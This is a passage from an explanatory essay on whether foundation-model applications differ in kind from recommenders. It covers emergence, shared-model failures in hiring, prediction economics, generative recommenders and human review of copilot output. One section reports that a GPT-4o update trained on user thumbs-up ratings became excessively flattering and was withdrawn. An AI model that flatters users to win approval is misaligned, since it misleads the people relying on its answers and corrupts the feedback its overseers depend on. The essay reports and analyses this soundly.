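On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly when given no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was a record for systems that answered without looking anything up, including those fine-tuned for the task. GPT-3 did much worse on some other tests, and later models have long since surpassed it. It matters historically because users could set a task themselves when they used it.

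Brown and colleagues did not settle whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The answer matters for explaining how these models work, but either way the shop can change the task without training data or an engineer.

A model's accuracy can depend a good deal on how the user presents the task. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples. Nothing in the plain passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so the model also gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence equally well. Brown and colleagues therefore rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several worked examples, and the score rose to 86.4%. With only one example it was 72.5%, lower than with none.

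### Why generated text is harder to check

A system that picks one item from a catalogue of 10,000 has 10,000 possible answers. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different texts of 100 tokens (roughly 75 words).

These numbers exaggerate the contrast. Nearly all the possible texts are gibberish, and a recommender that shows ten items in order can produce about 10⁴⁰ different pages, also too many for anyone to review. But all those pages draw on the same 10,000 items. At a minute per item, one person could check the whole catalogue in 167 hours, about a month's work, before the first customer saw it. Nobody can check generated replies in advance, so each one needs checking after the model writes it.

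Checking a generative model's output also means checking whether it is true. A recommended film may be a poor choice, but it exists, whereas a generated reply can cite a refund policy that the shop has never had. Training doesn't rule this out, because the loss measures how well the model predicted the text, whether or not the text was true. The model can therefore assign a high probability to a false sentence that resembles many true ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. The test questions were picked because GPT-3 models tended to get them wrong, so the result is weak evidence about everyday questions, but it does show that a model can write fluently and still repeat falsehoods.

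Often there is no single right answer either, as Mitchell and colleagues noted. A clerk who reads a generated apology has no original to compare it with. LAMBADA could be scored only because its designers treated the original last word as the only correct answer, although other words would also have made sense.

Some generated outputs are easier to check than others. A sum, for example, has one correct answer, which a calculator can confirm. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on the task as well as the technology, and is greatest for open-ended text about facts the reviewer would have to look up.

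### What emerges and what becomes shared

Bommasani and colleagues described two trends in the thirty years of development that led to these models. One is *emergence*, their term for system behaviour that comes from training rather than explicit construction. The other is *homogenization*, the spread of the same methods, and eventually the same models, across many applications.

| Stage | What emerges | What becomes shared |
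|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform a task | The learning algorithm, such as logistic regression |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features that predictions depend on | The design of the neural network |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Whole functions, such as in-context learning | The trained model itself |

At the first stage, programmers stopped writing the rules for a decision and used algorithms to derive them from past examples. People still had to choose the features, the facts about each case that the algorithm used, such as a loan applicant's missed payments. At the second stage, neural networks learned useful features from raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph. At the third, developers trained one model on broad data and adapted it to many tasks. Faster hardware, the Transformer network design and far more training text made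 this practical. After 2019, so many researchers built on BERT that nearly all the leading language systems were adapted from a few models.

The boundaries between the stages are less tidy than the table suggests. The Netflix models of 2006 to 2009 found their own features of films, such as quirkiness, before deep learning became popular. In-context learning was also at least partly expected, although Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody had anticipated it. OpenAI had already tried it with GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, with poor results, and Brown and colleagues set out to test whether it would improve with size.

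The third stage can still change a whole field. *Computer Audition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Tsangko and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine-listening researchers used to build separate systems to classify a scene, detect single sounds or write captions. One foundation model can now handle several of these tasks. It can describe a sound in free text, as the captioning systems could, while the classifiers and detectors could only pick from a fixed list of labels such as "car passing by".

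Bommasani and colleagues were mainly concerned about the combination of the two trends. Because a model's abilities emerge during training, its developers don't fully know its flaws, and the many applications that share the model inherit them. Schneider (2022) adds in *Foundation models in brief* that applications can come to depend on the same few datasets and organisations, as well as the same few models.

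### Whether shared models fail the same people

If every employer used the same flawed system, an applicant it wrongly rejected would be rejected everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) devised a measure of this effect in *Picking on the Same Person*. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people independently, 1% of people would be failed by both. If the actual share is 3%, the measure is 3.

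They first tested shared training data, using German credit records and US census surveys. In one condition, models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different people's records in the same dataset. Sharing the records generally made the models fail more of the same people but hardly changed each model's error rate, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could have missed it.

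The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, one model predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph wore earrings, and another predicted whether they wore a necklace. Some pairs of models were trained from scratch, and others were adapted from CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers expected the pairs built on CLIP to be wrong about the same people more often, but the pairs trained from scratch were. A possible reason is that the models trained only on the celebrity photographs learned the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader training made the models adapted from it less likely to do so.

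A second experiment adapted RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to four text-sorting tasks. As expected, failures overlapped most with the method that left all of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged. But a method that left 99.92% of them unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that could change them all. The four collections of text involved different people, so the team could compare failures only by gender, not person by person. Sharing a model can therefore concentrate failures, but the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to how much.

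Real hiring data show that the problem is older than generative applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. It trained its models on how an employer's existing staff played these games. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of the applications for a position, and employers typically rejected these without anyone considering them.

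Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. To check whether these people had simply applied for unsuitable jobs, the researchers ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have received a recommendation from at least one. They also looked at an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to large US firms, where the rate of rejection by every firm was about what independent decisions would produce. So one vendor's risk scores were enough to create the pattern, without a language model.

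Language models could spread it further, because even models from competing companies resemble one another. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten providers choose between pairs of invented applicants. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten models turned down rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

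Some of this agreement was an improvement, since the post-trained models were better at matching skills and experience to the job. But they were also 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants than before post-training. The share of applicants that every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. These were simulated decisions by fairly small models, so the rates may not apply to real employers.

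*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models also tend to agree when they are wrong. This makes asking a second model a weaker check on the first. A clerk who sees two models agree may feel more confident than the agreement justifies, because both may have made the same mistake.

### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues defined "emergence" more narrowly, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

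Experts had also misjudged what larger models would be able to do. GPT-3 scored at about chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or its next-token training was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later scored clearly above chance.

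Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. Assuming for simplicity that the digits are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
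|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The first and last columns change steadily, but the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, it improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest.

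This explains a good deal, but an all-or-nothing measure is sometimes the right one. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. A shop that pays refunds needs the whole amount to be right, so for the shop, the model goes from useless to useful over a fairly short range of sizes, even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

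Later experiments found thresholds that do not depend on how the tests are scored. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of different sizes through training. On four difficult tests, the models scored at chance until their average loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 11%, and then their scores rose. When the team rescored two of these tests with partial credit, the threshold remained. Scores rose gradually beyond it, so this is evidence more of a starting point than of a sudden leap.

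Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They reset part of a small language model at random and retrained it, 80 times, on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs fell into two groups. Some models never learned the required answer format and scored close to zero. The others learned it and scored at least as well as guessing. A larger model learned the format every time.

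In similar experiments on addition, the chance of success rose gradually with model size, although each training run either largely succeeded or largely failed. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they may see a jump where the odds of success have risen only a little. Nobody has repeated the largest models' training often enough to show that the same holds for them.

The dispute is unresolved. Many of the reported jumps result from how tasks were scored, but some remain under measures that give partial credit. Either way, performance on a given task is still hard to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that a model's score on a task often follows from its training compute under controlled conditions, but that the pattern frequently breaks in realistic settings. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*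 (2025) adds that performance on a task can get worse as models grow before it gets better.

Whether abilities arrive suddenly matters less for the comparison with recommenders. Netflix's engineers knew before training that their model would predict ratings. A language model's developers know that it will predict tokens, but they have to find out after training whether it can add, translate or draft a contract, and how it fails when it can't. They would have to do this even if every ability improved smoothly.

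### Foundation models on the first three points

*What the system puts out* is the clearest difference in kind, because checking a new text is a different job from checking a ranking or a number. This difference applies only when the model composes something. Google's search engine uses BERT as one of the signals for ranking pages, and the models in Bone and colleagues' experiment chose one of two applicants. In such uses, a foundation model does the job of a recommender or a risk score, and checking its output is much the same as before.

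*How many tasks one model serves* gives a mixed result. A model's ability to translate poetry adds no work for a clerk who reviews its refund replies. The change is greater for whoever approves the system before release. A lender can test a default score against past loans, but no one can test a general model on every request users might make. Sharing models increases the risk that many organisations will fail the same people, but pymetrics' scores had already created that risk, so this part of the difference is one of degree.

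*Who specifies the task* is a difference in kind when users write their own requests, because the request then needs checking too. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200 metres, which leaves unclear what the table should include. If a model returns only the men's records, a reviewer has to decide whether the model made a mistake or the request was too vague. An officer using a default score never faces this question, because the developers fixed the task before training. The difference shrinks if a shop writes one set of instructions, tests it and uses it for every customer. The shop has then fixed the task much as those developers did, except that anyone who can edit the instructions can change it in a minute.

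## The case for a difference of degree, and recommenders built as generative models

Language models and recommenders both estimate probabilities from records of what people have done. Some economists, social scientists and engineers think this similarity matters more than language models' ability to generate new text. If they are right, a copilot is a more capable system of the same kind as those behind credit scores and feeds, and people can oversee it in much the same way.

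In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treated AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. When something becomes cheap, the things people use with it tend to become more valuable, and the economists argued that for prediction these are data and human judgment.

### Cheap prediction and human judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give both words exact meanings. Prediction is using known information to generate new information, which covers sorting photographs as well as forecasting. Judgment is working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. To decide, someone picks the action with the highest value of this sum over all the possible situations:

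Σ P(situation | data) × payoff(action, situation)

The software supplies the probabilities and a person supplies the payoffs.

Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose a model estimates a 3% chance of fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank £200, and refusing an honest one costs it £5 in lost business. Approving has an expected cost of 0.03 × £200, or £6. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.97 × £5, or £4.85, so the bank should refuse. If the bank decides that offending an honest customer costs it £10 instead, the expected cost of refusing rises to £9.70 and the bank should approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 3%.

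When a machine replaces a person's predictions, someone else may make the judgments that depend on them. A system that reads scans might give a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Someone must then weigh the harm of a needless biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether a radiologist is the best person to do this, or whether the decision will move to another doctor or to someone in a new kind of job.

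In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Goldfarb said he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He still describes generative AI as computational statistics. In a Rotman School of Management article about a course on generative AI, he says that a human decides which predictions an AI should make and what to do with them.

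Writing a contract fits their definition of prediction, because the software uses known information (the request and the patterns in its training text) to generate new information. But when prediction is defined this broadly, a person may not have a separate job to do. The bank gets a probability and adds its own costs, whereas a law firm that asks for a supply contract gets a finished draft. Suppose the draft caps the supplier's liability at £50,000. The model estimated which words were likely to follow the request. It gave no estimate of how likely a late delivery is or how much one would hurt the client, though the right cap depends on both. A lawyer can still judge whether £50,000 is enough, but must first notice that the cap is a choice.

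So contract-writing counts as prediction only in a sense too loose to show that judgment stays with people. Agrawal and colleagues had in any case assumed that it does, writing in a footnote to their 2019 chapter that "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They assumed this because, outside simple, closed settings, no AI could yet work out what a person values. Developers have since partly got around this by asking people to rate a model's answers and then training the model to give answers that people would rate highly, which amounts to predicting judgment. Goldfarb accepts in the interview that predicting judgment is possible in principle with enough data, but adds that there may never be enough, that tastes change, and that nobody sees what would have happened after a different choice.

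### Where the judgment goes

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since revised their account. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they split a task such as writing into producing the text, noticing what to write about or improve (opportunity judgment), and judging whether the result "does the job" (payoff judgment). They say that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgment. How much is left for the person then depends on how good the tool is at each.

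Their model also describes how a sensible worker responds to a better tool. In one simple version, the chance of a good result is √(e + θ), where e is the worker's effort and θ is the quality of the tool. Suppose the worker gains 1.6 from a good result and loses 1 for each unit of effort. The worker then picks the effort that maximizes 1.6 × √(e + θ) − e.

| | Best effort | Chance of a good result | Net benefit |
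|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (θ = 0) | 0.64 | 80% | 0.64 |
| With a tool (θ = 0.3) | 0.34 | 80% | 0.94 |

The worker gains only by working less, and the result is no better. This depends on the formula. In the paper's medical example, a diagnostic tool raises accuracy, and in the general model quality can rise or fall. Still, an employer can't assume that giving a capable person a good tool will improve their work.

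Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because someone would have to specify the judgment in advance, and better tools make live human judgment more valuable. That doesn't hold for every job. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) notes that strong call-centre workers differed from weak ones in how well they predicted the best reply, and AI predicted it as well as the strong workers did. Judgment mattered less there because the stakes were lower and more people had the judgment required. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) finds that routine workers may be displaced completely in the long run if AI becomes nearly as efficient as the most gifted people.

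Specifying judgment in advance is also common. Once people at the bank have made that judgment, settling on £200 and £5, its software can refuse payments with no one in the loop for each one. YouTube's engineers also specified their judgment in advance when they chose watch time as the target for feeds.

With foundation models, some of that choice moves to another company. Goldfarb says that an organisation that picks a vendor is delegating its sense of what matters to that vendor, and that a few model builders could gain extraordinary power because AI applies their judgment so widely. The economist Maximilian Kasy goes further in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), arguing that people mostly object to AI because they disagree with its objective, and that whoever controls the data and other inputs chooses that objective. On this view, people will still make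 the judgments that matter, but they may not be the people who use the system or are affected by it.

The prediction argument is therefore good evidence of continuity in one respect, because somebody still sets the target, as with recommenders, but it gives little reason to expect a person to look at each decision.

### Language models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) makes a different case for continuity. It compares large models with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A price summarizes a great deal about production, so people can buy bread without knowing anything about wheat. A language model summarizes an enormous body of text, and its summary is also incomplete but useful. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot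 for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Recommenders belong to the same family. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, describes both feeds and language models as "coarse-grainings", simplified summaries that keep some features of a complicated world and drop the rest. GroupLens fits this description well, since Ken's predicted rating was a summary of what Lee and Meg thought.

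Belonging to the same family as earlier technologies doesn't mean that large models differ from them only in degree, though, and Farrell and colleagues do not claim that it does. They think the comparison makes large models look more consequential, because print and markets helped transform whole societies. They also point out that earlier technologies needed new institutions to temper their effects, such as editors and libel laws for print and deposit insurance for markets. Print changed how text had to be checked, even though it belonged to the same family as handwriting. A reader could correct a scribe's mistake in a single copy, but a printer's mistake spoiled the whole run, so somebody had to read the proofs first.

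Farrell and colleagues' argument is most open to challenge on agents. They hold that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, which learn about a changing world and form new goals, and that "scaling" (adding data and computing power) won't change this. Only 17 months later, the leading companies on Madrona's list offered systems that complete whole jobs. Farrell and colleagues could answer that people still set these systems' goals, and that developers built them with tools and extra training as well as scale. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, an essay for labour economists, likewise warns that even experienced observers mistake fluency for agency.

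Whether a system has goals, however, hardly matters to the person checking its work. Farrell and Shalizi say that bureaucracies have no intentions of their own, but a bureaucracy can still refuse someone a permit. Likewise, the shop's agent can send a £40 refund to the wrong customer without having any goals.

The comparison helps predict where checking is most needed. A statistical model trained for good average performance does best on common cases and worst on rare or new ones, and Farrell and Shalizi note that its output may not show which kind of case it is handling. This is true of both film recommenders and contract-drafting tools. They also point out that companies can retrain a feed's models cheaply and often, while the most advanced language models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. A shop that finds a fault in its language model usually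 has to work around it with instructions or extra checks until the developer releases a new version.

### How a recommender can generate an item

Engineers have started to build recommenders that work like language models. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one of the largest, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Kuaishou's older system passed videos through several stages of selection and ranking, much as YouTube's did. It had to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in under half a second, and used over half its computing resources for communication and storage. OneRec replaces these stages with a single model that generates the next video for a person the way a language model generates the next word.

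OneRec gives each video a code of three tokens. Kuaishou has billions of videos and more arrive constantly, so giving each its own token, as a language model does with common words, would be impractical. To make the code, OneRec first turns the video into a list of numbers, using the caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover picture and five frames. Training adjusts these lists so that videos liked by the same people get similar numbers, which is the old principle of collaborative filtering.

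The system then sorts the videos into groups, and sorts them again by how far each one is from the centre of its group. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that just two numbers describe a video, 7.3 and 2.1:

1. The nearest group centre is at (7, 2), and its label is 12. Subtracting it leaves (0.3, 0.1).
2. Among a second set of centres, the one nearest to this remainder is at (0.2, 0.1), with the label 5. Subtracting it leaves (0.1, 0).
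3. In a third set, the nearest is at (0.1, 0), with the label 31.

The video's code is 12-5-31. A video with the code 12-5-40 is probably very similar, and one whose code starts with 80 is probably quite different. With 1,000 groups at each of the three steps, 3,000 tokens are enough for a billion codes.

OneRec also turns a person's history into a sequence. It takes in basic facts such as age and gender, the person's last 20 videos, 256 that they responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. It then predicts the code of the next video one token at a time. If it gives token 12 a probability of 8%, then token 5 a probability of 30%, then token 31 a probability of 25%, the whole code has a probability of 0.08 × 0.30 × 0.25, or 0.6%. Finally, the system looks up the video with that code.

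So far the model has learned only what people tend to watch next. A further round of training uses a separate reward model to score its suggestions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model can also choose among several generated suggestions before the person sees any. Developers of chat assistants use a similar method to train their models on human ratings.

Other companies have borrowed different parts of the approach. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta, describes a design called HSTU. It arranges a person's history as one sequence, alternating each item with the person's response to it, such as liking or skipping, and predicts what comes next. A version with 1.5 trillion parameters improved results by 12.4% in live tests. In 2025, Netflix engineers described a foundation model trained on members' viewing histories. Many of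 the company's specialised recommenders could share its results.

### What the live tests found

Most of the published gains come from companies that tested a new recommender against their existing one by showing the new one to a small share of users.

| System | Where and how | Change against the older system |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* (2025), the first version | Kuaishou's main page, 1% of traffic | Watch time +1.68% |
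| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou and its Lite app | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |
| *OneLoc* (2025) | Kuaishou, local services, 10% of traffic for a week | Orders +17.9% |
| *UniRec* (2026) | The online shop Shopee, 20% of traffic | Orders +4.8% |

These figures measure different things, so the large gain for local services doesn't mean OneLoc is the best design. Small percentages can also be worth a lot to a large platform. For ten days, Kuaishou tested a later system, which adds a slower "thinking" stage, in part of its local-services business, and the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) puts the extra revenue at hundreds of millions of yuan a year. OneRec also cost about a tenth as much to run as the stages it replaced, and Shopee's new system responded in 110 milliseconds instead of 266.

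It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from generating items. In the technical report's tests, the generative model without the final selection by the reward model roughly matched the old system, adding only 0.01% and 0.06% to the time people spent in the two apps. Nearly all the gain came from using the reward model to choose among the generative model's suggestions. The first OneRec paper suggests that size mattered more. A model with 0.1 billion parameters raised watch time by 0.57%, one with a billion raised it by 1.21%, and training the larger model on preferences brought the gain to 1.68%. Whatever the model, the choice of goal mattered a good deal, as it did with Amazon's film recommender in 2014.

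The familiar difficulty of recommending new items also returned. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test in which likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%. But views of new videos, which have little or no viewing history to learn from, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite app. As with earlier feeds, viewers couldn't see which videos they weren't being shown. A paper from October 2026 on rarely chosen items is titled *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, so the problem evidently persists.

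For Brazilian users of Kwai, Kuaishou's overseas app, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate generators for watch time, sharing and new videos, and engineers set a quota for each. Compared with the ordinary OneRec, this raised the measure for new videos by 2.09% and time in the app by 0.37%. The quotas are a human decision about the whole feed, like YouTube's demotion of borderline content. Kwai also still uses separate ranking stages after generation, so recommenders that use a single model for everything are not yet universal.

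### A generated code still points to an existing video

These systems weaken the argument that generating tokens makes an application new in kind. OneRec generates tokens, as a contract-drafting tool does, but it shows the viewer a video that somebody made and uploaded, and the viewer's job is the same as it was under YouTube's system in 2016. If the model generates a code that matches no video, nothing plays, whereas an invented refund policy can still mislead a customer.

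Engineers who work on both sorts of system make the same distinction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), most of them from LinkedIn, Amazon, TikTok and Microsoft, write in *Survey for Landing Generative AI in Social and E-commerce Recsys* that companies can keep their existing tests when generative AI only improves retrieval and ranking, because the final form of the recommendation doesn't change. When the system writes explanations or other text for customers, they say, it needs different measures, and the text can often be assessed only once the system is running. In their experience, even a modest amount of expert review was highly effective.

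The breadth of a foundation model doesn't have to change how people check its output either. Gong, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained *BehaveGPT* on records of what people did on their phones. It can predict someone's next action, generate a longer sequence of actions, or adapt to new data. In its main test, though, every prediction is one of 39 kinds of behaviour, such as reading news or working, so a reviewer always knows the possible answers. A company can evidently use the method of language modelling without starting from a language model, since with enough data, versions trained only on behaviour did better than versions that started from one.

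Some generative recommenders create new content as well as selecting items from a catalogue. Huang and colleagues include systems that create advertising slogans, product designs and personalised explanations. A feed might show an existing cookery video with a newly generated sentence saying that it suits people with a nut allergy. The video needs no more checking than before, but a false sentence could harm someone with an allergy. The video and the sentence can therefore need different kinds of check, even if the same model selected the video and wrote the sentence.

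### Chat assistants that recommend, and answers that please

Chat assistants have moved in the opposite direction, from writing text to recommending products. OpenAI added product suggestions to ChatGPT's search in April 2025. Conversational recommenders existed before then, but Huang and colleagues explain that they mostly relied on prepared templates. With a language model, a shopper can ask for a waterproof jacket under £100 for a tall teenager who hates bright colours.

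The reply combines an old kind of output with a new one. The jackets exist, so choosing among them is much like choosing from a ranked list. The accompanying descriptions, such as "taped seams, runs long in the sleeve," may be new and may be wrong. The shopper also specified the task, and can't tell whether a poor suggestion reflects a bad choice by the system or a vague request.

Training assistants on user approval gives them a weakness that recommendation feeds already had. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. YouTube had run into much the same problem when it ranked videos by clicks, because it too had rewarded something easy to count and got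 more of it than it wanted.

This is a strong point for continuity, since both problems have the same cause and the same remedy, a better target. But a wrong answer that pleases the user is harder to detect than a misleading clip. Short watch times expose the clip, whereas someone who is told that a weak business plan is excellent may give the answer a thumbs-up and never learn otherwise. The user is often the only person who checks the answer, and ratings can't reveal an error the user hasn't noticed. An evaluator has to compare the answer with the plan, which is the same work as checking any other new text.

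Deciding whether an application differs in kind from earlier ones therefore requires comparing them for each use, on the four points that affect the person checking, because neither the training method nor the product name settles the question.

| Point of comparison | Kind or degree? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the system puts out | Kind when it composes, degree when it selects | A reviewer must check new text for false statements and omissions. An item from a catalogue already exists, even if a model generated its code. |
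| How many tasks one model serves | Mostly degree | A reviewer still checks one output at a time, though a general model is harder to test before release. |
| Who specifies the task | Kind when users write their own requests, degree when a company fixes the instructions | With a free-form request, a reviewer must also ask whether the request was clear. |
| Whether the system shows or acts | Degree | Feeds ranked videos and trading software placed orders without approval long before 2022. An agent's work can be harder to check, but mainly because the agent composes its own series of steps. |

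## Copilots from 2021: does a person who reviews AI output improve it?

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot. As a programmer types, Copilot sends the surrounding code to a language model and shows the model's continuation in grey after the cursor. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion and then edit it, or dismiss it by continuing to type. No suggestion enters the file without that keypress, so the programmer is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The same arrangement soon spread to emails, reports and customer service replies, and in 2022 it was Lamanna's main example of keeping humans in the loop.

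A review step lets a person stop bad output but doesn't ensure that they will. To find out whether the person improves the output, researchers have to compare the person's score alone, the model's score alone, and their score together. Most early studies of copilots left out the model's own score.

### Early experiments on writing, customer support and consulting

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. This group finished in 40% less time than the others. Experienced people from the same occupations, who didn't know who had used ChatGPT, graded the group's work 18% higher. Participants who had scored poorly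 on the first task gained the most.

The graders also marked raw ChatGPT output, and people who had used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output did. A third of those given access said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Just over half said they had edited it, but on average they worked for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and those who spent longer did not get better grades. So the model accounted for the whole improvement, and human review added nothing the graders could detect.

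That result provides little evidence about factual accuracy, though. The tasks called for clear, fairly generic writing, and Noy and Zhang didn't require factual accuracy, partly because checking every statement would have cost too much. The experiment therefore couldn't reward the kind of checking a shop clerk does when comparing a draft with the order record.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15%. It never answered customers by itself, so the study doesn't show whether the agents improved its suggestions.

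Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The study circulated as a working paper from September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The model was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks to develop a new shoe, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work about 30% higher. The less skilled half gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the gains in customer support had also gone mainly to less skilled workers.

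The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential to grow. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes. The researchers chose the task because GPT-4 got it wrong when given all the material.

| | Recommended the right brand | Coherence, out of 10 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
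| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

Most consultants with GPT-4 still reached the right answer, so many must have overruled it or worked around it. But they would have done better without it. The training seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is only weakly significant.

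The graders who scored coherence did not know which brand was right, and they found the AI users' reports more persuasive even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager reviewing the consultants' reports would have had the same difficulty telling a wrong recommendation from a right one. This was a single task, chosen so that one model would fail at it, so it shows what can happen when a copilot is wrong but not how often that happens.

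### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, from 106 experiments that measured all three scores. To combine tests with different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

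People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with an open-ended answer | +0.19 |
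| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The averages therefore mostly measure the effect of letting people make the final decision. This worked well when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, the result was worse than the AI's alone. Showing people explanations of the AI's output or its level of confidence made no significant difference.

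The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an employer may not know beforehand which one that will be. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that in a field such as radiology, a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth having even if the average score falls. Results varied enormously between experiments, so −0.23 doesn't predict the effect in any particular office.

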